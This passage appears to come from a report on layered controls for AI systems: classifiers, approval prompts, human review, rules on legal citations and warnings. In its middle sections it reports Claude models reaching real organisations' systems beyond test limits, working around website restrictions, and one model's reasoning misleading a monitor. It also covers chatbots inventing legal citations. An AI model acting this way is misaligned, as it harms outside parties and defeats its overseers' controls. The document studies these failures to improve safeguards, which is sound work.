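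Settings can also fail in unexpected ways. An administrator can try to make auto mode safer by writing a new, stricter list of refusals. If the new list omits a short marker that stands for the built-in list, it replaces the built-in list and removes auto mode's most important rule, the ban on sending data outside.

Even a good filter protects only the routes where it is installed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes gaps of this kind on platforms used by outside contractors. In one incident, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

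### The open network

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September.

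In these tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

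The closed network was supposed to be the barrier. The sentence in the prompt only described that barrier, so it offered no protection once the description was false. It didn't forbid the models to use the internet, and the prompts didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise. The false description may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

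That reason doesn't fully excuse the models' behaviour. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

A clear instruction probably would not have been enough. Anthropic suggested in July that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were out of bounds. It then built simulated versions of the incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulation made crossing the limits unusually tempting, and the newer models always stated, before acting, that their surroundings were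 simulated. But a closed network works however tempting the forbidden route is, and Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended.

Anthropic also checked whether its filters would have stopped the first three incidents. The cybersecurity safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. That failure supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier.

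### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests now run by default in a sandbox without internet access, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox under close supervision, which addresses the kind of flaw OpenAI's models found. Anthropic asked outside organisations to follow the same practices when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

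A new classifier watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the protection doesn't depend on how quickly that person responds. Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise.

The prompts must now also state the limits of the exercise as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the network turns out to be open, the model can still follow the instruction, but a claim that it has no internet access would be false just when it needs guidance.

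The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during its tests, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

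In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, in which Claude models had worked around restrictions on real websites, with minimal consequences. In some cases they used an ordinary web service to get around a real barrier, the limits in the tool that fetches pages for them. Anthropic then cut off live web access altogether for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Removing live access removes the need for such limits.

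### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Cutting the connection also makes a test less realistic, because a model that will later work on the open web may behave differently offline. Every engineering control has some drawback of this kind, and it can be serious, as when the hospital drug block delayed treatment for four patients. Ziosi and colleagues expect AI guardrails to let through some harmful behaviour and block some legitimate use.

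Because dangerous actions are rare, even a classifier with a low rate of mistaken blocks can stop more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. At the rates for the early version of auto mode, the classifier would stop 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. With only the quick first decision, it would stop about 93 dangerous actions but also almost 8,500 harmless ones, and many developers would probably switch it off.

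When auto mode blocks an action by mistake, the agent usually tries another way, so the mistake leads to one retry instead of ending the session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. This figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so it can't show on its own that auto mode does useful work without slowing down legitimate tasks, although Anthropic presents it as evidence of this.

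Organisations can reduce mistaken blocks by giving the classifier a list of the servers and storage locations they trust. Adding the company's own servers to the list, for example, prevents a common false alarm when an agent sends code to them. However, each addition gives a misdirected agent one more place to send data without triggering the check. Developers can also add their own exceptions, which can override some of the organisation's rules.

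A structural barrier disrupts work least when no legitimate task needs the blocked action. The bank's list of approved suppliers, for example, causes no disruption until the firm finds a new supplier. A coding agent sometimes needs to delete files, so a complete ban would make it less useful. The developer can let the agent delete files in a copy of the project, use a filter to screen each deletion, or approve the deletions personally. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

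## Administrative controls: rules, human review and approval prompts

A person who checks each change a coding agent wants to make to a live system is an administrative control. The check changes how people work and leaves the agent's abilities as they were. Warnings and training belong to the same level of the hierarchy, but rules and review try to control what people do with the AI more directly. They take five main forms, which the firm with the AI office assistant could use as follows:

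- A use policy tells staff what they may do with the assistant. It might forbid them to give it customers' medical details.
- A named responsibility makes one person answerable for a task, such as keeping the list of approved suppliers correct.
- In second-person review, a colleague checks work that somebody else prepared with the assistant, such as a contract.
- An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action the assistant is about to take, such as a payment.
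- Incident reporting collects mistakes and near misses, so that the firm can change something afterwards.

A use policy works only if people follow it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US Justice Department attorney who violated department policy by uploading confidential documents to a public AI platform. Blocking the platform on office computers would have enforced the same rule without relying on the attorney to follow it.

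Incident reporting comes too late for the people already harmed, but it can lead to stronger controls. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents did more than the user intended, such as trying to alter a live database. It used recorded cases like these to tune and test auto mode, which automatically checks its coding agent's actions.

### A barrier that depends on attention

An approval prompt is an administrative control, although it resembles an engineering control in that the agent stops until the user responds. The prompt relies on the user to read the request, understand it and refuse if the action is dangerous, so a user who answers without reading may let a dangerous action through.

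Users gain little from reading approval requests carefully when few are dangerous. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and one request is dangerous. A user who approves everything unread is right 999 times. Spending 20 seconds on each request would take more than five and a half hours, and the user can't know in advance whether any of them is dangerous.

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and later reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the actions were safe.

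Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. According to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands through without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

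In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people refuse a command they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

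Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

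If both controls had been used and either could stop a command, 110 commands would still have gotten through. Auto mode alone let through 116, so adding human review would have prevented six misses, about 5%. Adding auto mode to human review would have cut misses from 910 to 110.

The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They caught only six, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Some commands may be harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. A human reviewer is therefore a less independent backup than one might expect.

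The table also suggests caution about letting users overrule blocks. If they could overrule every block and decided as these testers did, they would allow 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode stopped. They would probably check a command more carefully if software had already flagged it, but many clinicians in the Philadelphia drug trial reordered the blocked drug within minutes.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain part of the decline.

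### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published the figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval would have had no consequences for them. But other features should have helped them. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps.

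Even if developers were three times as vigilant on their own projects, they would still approve about 59% of dangerous commands, compared with the 11% that auto mode missed. However, a developer who carefully reads every command could do better than auto mode. Anthropic said that switching from careful manual approval to an early version of auto mode was "arguably a regression".

A more serious gap is that the comparison doesn't report how often either side wrongly blocked commands. Software that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode almost certainly didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, because an early version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. But that figure comes from a different version and different commands, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much legitimate work the extra protection would have interrupted.

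From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

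These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. The percentages also describe flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer.

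### Why users reject plans

The same users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. So they read some requests, and the type of request seems to affect whether they do.

A plan describes what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. The agent presents it once, at the start of a task, in ordinary language. Rejecting a bad plan also saves the user time, whereas rejecting a command usually delays the work. A command may be one of hundreds and is often hard to read, and judging whether it is dangerous can require knowledge of the system that the user doesn't have.

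Many users probably rejected plans because they preferred another approach, not because the plans were dangerous. Anthropic has not tested how many users would notice a harmful step in an otherwise sensible plan, and a good plan can still lead to a bad command later. The 39% figure shows that people still pay attention when they review plans, which is necessary for catching danger but may not be enough.

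### Attentive reviewers who still miss the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the output rather than just clicking through prompts, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure. Sometimes they had useful evidence and misread it. Their confidence hardly varied from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so a manager could not have used their confidence to tell good reviews from bad ones.

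Studies have found that people sometimes trust advice from algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the available human. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews evidence of both and concludes that the effect of such advice depends heavily on the setting.

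In a much-cited 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave participants the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Later accounts of the results differ. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, participants who saw the algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities. The two accounts may describe different outcomes, since a person can make better predictions and still make worse decisions. In both accounts, having a human at the end of the process did not guarantee a better result.

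Some human reviewers improve on an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* describes research on 62 judges, a few of whom did so, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm didn't use. This matches the pattern with plans, where users also know things the agent doesn't. However, the evidence is thin. One review of research on algorithms in court rated more than half of its studies as at serious risk of bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on human oversight either uses artificial tasks or has no data.

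Companies nevertheless rely on human review more than on anything else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. It can also be hard to predict from a system's accuracy how much review it will need. In another study the paper cites, the benchmark scores of two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm that handles 1,000 tasks a week would have to pay for 96 more reviews each week with the first system.

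### Giving reviewers fewer decisions

Even attentive reviewers need the right conditions to be effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several, such as knowing that they may overrule the system, facing no career penalty for doing so, and having the relevant information when they decide. Managers can introduce a penalty by accident. For example, a bookkeeper whose manager counts invoices processed per hour has a reason to approve them all. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that research has overlooked how reviewers' jobs are organised and has concentrated on the technology and on what reviewers can perceive.

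Suppose the office assistant makes 200 payments a month, 198 of them to suppliers the firm already uses. Asking the bookkeeper to approve all 200 risks approval fatigue. The firm could instead let the bank enforce the supplier list and the daily limit, and ask the bookkeeper only about the two new suppliers. The bookkeeper would phone each one on a number found somewhere other than the invoice, which can expose a fraud that checking the invoice would not reveal. With only two calls a month, the bookkeeper would have time to make them properly.

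The firm can also check its reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a harmless test request. If the bookkeeper approves three out of four fake suppliers, the firm learns that its review step is mostly ineffective before a real fraudster exploits it.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of what rules achieve when they depend on people, because lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. When a lawyer asks a chatbot for legal authority, it may invent a case with a plausible name and number. Rule 11 of the US federal rules for civil cases makes a named person responsible, because the lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it.

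In July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how its conduct rules apply to generative AI. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that AI-tainted filings persisted despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's later *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

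Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

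Not all of these people had professional duties. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts about 587 entries involving a lawyer and 885 involving a person without one in the US part of Charlotin's database. But decisions involving lawyers also rose, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The total has recently begun to grow more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database now seems to contain about 230 more decisions from before 2026 than it did last December. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered, and mostly credits better AI models and tools for the slowdown. If that explanation is right, changing the product did more to slow the growth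 than the rules had. But in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so this year's models may well be better.

### Fines, suspensions and a missing check

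Courts have responded with increasingly heavy penalties. The 19 US cases in Vaquill's list include fines starting at $2,000 and one total of $110,204, most of it for the other side's legal fees. Courts have also suspended lawyers, removed them from cases and, in the $110,204 case, permanently dismissed the client's claims. A federal appeals court wrote in March 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". But a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer only $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

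A Delaware case shows that a firm can have nearly every administrative control in place and still file invented law. According to Brinsa, the firm had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff, and the lawyer who signed the brief led its AI subcommittee. The lawyer used an AI tool to revise the brief and assigned the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. When the other side pointed out fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In the order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. In November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

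Review by a second person can make each person less careful. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a brief with an invented case among its 58 citations. The lawyer who drafted it knew that partners would review it. Lead counsel did review it but didn't regard checking the cases as part of that job, and neither lawyer had the specific task of opening the cited cases. The firm had once required approval from its leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief, but had replaced this with a rule that users must review the output meticulously.

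Penalties for lawyers who file invented citations have not worked as well as those at the Norwegian metalworks that dismissed workers for not wearing goggles. A supervisor can see from across the room that a worker has no goggles on, but an unchecked citation looks the same as a checked one until a reader tries to find the case. Careless lawyers are therefore punished late and only some of the time. The penalties may still have prevented many invented citations, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

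*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderators and journal review had caught only a fraction of them.

The errors are also becoming harder for human reviewers to spot. In February 2026, a US appeals court noted that they now often involve false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In one California brief, most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the 23 quotations were not. The lawyer had used several other AI platforms to check the draft for mistakes but had not read the result before filing it.

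Courts could instead check every filing automatically when it arrives, so that lawyers would not have to remember to do it. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web on excerpts from briefs with planted errors. It caught all the non-existent cases, 82.6% of the misquotations and 84% of the real cases that a brief misdescribed, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Such a filter would catch invented cases immediately, but it would still miss about one in six misdescribed cases, and lawyers who knew about it might read their authorities even less carefully than they do now.

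## Warnings, disclaimers and reminders

ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes, so many of the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings had probably seen a warning. Such a notice costs the developer almost nothing and does not change the product. It protects users only if it changes what they do.

### From message to action

The psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, breaks this process into steps. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, describes how a source sends a message through a channel, such as a label or a screen, to a receiver. The receiver must then complete six steps, and a failure at any of them can stop the warning from working. The table applies these six steps to a notice under a chatbot's answer. The probabilities are invented, and each applies only to people who completed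 the previous step.

| Step | What the user does | Invented probability | Users left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention switch | Notices the message | 80% | 800 |
| Attention maintenance | Reads it to the end | 80% | 640 |
| Comprehension and memory | Understands that this answer could be wrong | 90% | 576 |
| Beliefs and attitudes | Believes it | 80% | 461 |
| Motivation | Thinks that checking is worth the effort | 60% | 276 |
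| Behaviour | Checks the answer | 90% | 249 |

Most users pass each step, but only a quarter of all users end up checking. A brighter notice that 95% of users saw would raise the number who check from 249 to about 296. Making the check so easy that 90% thought it worthwhile would raise it to about 373. Even these totals overstate the notice's effect, because some users would have checked without it.

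Experiments also show how much compliance with a warning depends on the effort it takes. In the 1980s Wogalter and colleagues put up a sign saying that a door was broken and could injure people. It had almost no effect unless another door was a few feet away. Signs about eye injuries at racquetball courts increased goggle use only where goggles were available right beside the court.

A warning's wording and position also affect whether people read and follow it. The University Record's *Product warning labels* describes experiments in which a researcher named Frantz used a hidden camera to film people unclogging a sink with drain cleaner and sealing a wooden plant stand. Moving information from the safety section of the label into the directions for use raised the share of people who read it from 48% to 82%. Replacing "use in a well-ventilated area" with "open a window" more than doubled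 the number who complied. With both changes, compliance was six times as high as with the original label.

By this standard, a general notice to check important information is weak because it doesn't specify what to check or how. A legal research tool could instead put "open this case before you cite it" next to each citation, with a link to the case.

### What product labels achieve

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 243 results from 66 articles, measured how strongly labels affect several of these steps. It reports correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

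| Outcome | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Correlations of 0.18 and 0.39 are substantial effects for a printed message. If half of the people in a study saw a label and half of all participants acted safely, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that 59% of those who saw the label acted safely, compared with 41% of the rest. With a correlation of 0.39, the figures would be about 70% and 30%.

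Labels that urge people to cut down or stop using a product affect behaviour less than judgement, as C-HIP would suggest. Labels about safe use show the opposite pattern, perhaps because people can follow an instruction to wear gloves without changing their opinion of the product. A message telling a chatbot user to check a dosage resembles a safe-use label, while one meant to make a teenager less attached to a companion chatbot resembles a cigarette label. If the pattern carries over to AI, it will be harder to change behaviour with the second kind of message.

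*The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* describes an earlier review in which mandatory health warnings on alcohol labels were associated with changes in people's intentions but not in their drinking. It rates that review as at high risk of bias, so the finding is tentative.

### When people stop responding

Habituation means responding less to something after repeated exposure to it. Hospitals have measured something close to this because their software records each time a doctor dismisses a drug alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found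 that physicians at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

A rising override rate is better evidence of habituation than a high one, which could also mean that doctors ignored the alerts from the start. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The share of alerts that doctors heeded fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%, although the alerts and the patients may also have changed.

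Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who dismissed drug interaction alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. According to *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, clinicians override alerts mainly because they consider the alerts irrelevant, and too many irrelevant alerts are thought to make clinicians less sensitive to the rest.

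Users can also learn to ignore a warning that is always true. *Warning* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making, argues that even useful warnings can backfire, partly because the behaviour they warn against is usually rewarding and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes. A chatbot user who skips checking an answer saves a few minutes, and the answer is usually correct. After 50 such answers, the user's experience contradicts the notice. Developers similarly learn to click through approval prompts after a long run of safe commands.

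The law professor Kip Viscusi, quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *The Duty to Warn*, says the tendency to "slap a warning" on things dilutes the impact of other warnings.

### The same notice under every answer

A standing disclaimer appears under every answer, whether correct or not, so it can make users more careful in general but doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

The evidence on whether a general disclaimer makes users more careful is mixed. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a misleading article written by AI. Telling readers that generative AI can make errors did not by itself reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. It did make a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. A general disclaimer may therefore help prepare users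 for a specific correction, but a chatbot user who gets a wrong answer usually doesn't receive a correction.

Another experiment, described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), had a better result. It gave people flawed AI advice on US law school admission test problems and numerical estimates, and compared a disclaimer with highlighted text and with advice that left the user to work out the answer. *PaperTrail* (2026), which seems to summarise the same experiment, reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. The other two measures reduced overreliance, but they often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept good advice while rejecting bad advice.

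*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested whether a disclaimer's position matters. The 52 participants rated short advisory texts that had no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, the average reported influence of the disclaimer ranged only from 3.12 to 3.40, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12, so the question probably measured something other than the disclaimer's influence. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information, a possible problem that is worth testing properly.

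### Signals on doubtful answers

A more promising design shows a warning only when an answer is likely to be wrong. In another invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers and ten are wrong. A signal that flags eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones would give the user 17 answers to check instead of 100, and almost half of the checks would find an error. The two unflagged wrong answers could become more dangerous than before, because users may take the lack of a flag as approval.

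Confidence signals work only if people respond to them, and so far people have responded weakly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most of the answers came with a high- or low-confidence signal in one of several forms, such as "85%" or "30%". People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The researchers assigned the signals regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how much a signal sways people but not whether an accurate one would help them. It also measured opinions of a screenshot, not whether anyone checked the answer.

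The response may have been weak partly because people disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it.

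*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured behaviour by giving 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

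None of the displays improved accuracy. People without one got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without a display). The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

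The AI's uncertainty scores were unreliable. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods without selecting for quality, and they note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Their study is therefore a fair test of displays that a developer could easily add today, but not of what an accurate signal could do.

Even an accurate warning may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Users who are warned to doubt an answer still need a way to find a better one, so a warning would help most if it came with a source they could read or a person they could ask.

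### Labelled deepfakes still influence viewers

A deepfake is a realistic video made with AI that appears to show someone doing or saying something they never did. The EU's AI Act requires people who make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The hope is that viewers who know a video is fake will disregard it.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments with 673 people in total (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026). The first two used a video of a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admitting to taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, others saw a deepfake, and a control group saw a version in which background noise covered the confession. The second experiment also compared a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake with a general warning that deepfakes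 exist. The table shows how many people in that experiment thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession obscured | 10.4% | not tested | not tested |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. That is a large effect for one sentence, but almost half of the viewers still relied on a video they had been told was fake. Some viewers did so even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, had similar results.

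The row for the real video shows that warnings can undermine real evidence. Falsely calling a genuine confession a deepfake made fewer people believe it, which is useful to anyone who wants to deny real evidence. The general warning also lowered guilt ratings after the real video, although it did not make people more likely to think that video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

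The fictional setting makes the results harder to interpret. Viewers knew almost nothing else about Carter, and some may have assumed that the confession was meant to be true within the story. Spearing and colleagues gave participants more information in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. Again, a specific warning reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. Even a warning combined with a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label on a busy social media page would probably have less effect.

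Some of the damage from a deepfake may not depend on people believing it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to think a deepfake was real but did not repair the politician's reputation. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, but that doesn't help if the vote takes place before then.

The main victim of a deepfake is often the person it depicts, who cannot control how viewers respond to the label. By contrast, a warning on drain cleaner is written for the person whose skin is at risk.

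### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require companion chatbots to remind people what they are talking to. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also send a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder must say that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. New York requires reminders for adults as well.

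Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher, doubt that periodically reminding people that a chatbot is not human will prevent emotional dependence. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasons. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human, and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them. Since confiding makes people feel closer, reminding them that it is not human could strengthen their attachment.

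Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot could also hurt them. According to University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, a reminder might increase the distress of someone who turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, and may do less harm in a less emotional conversation. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality.

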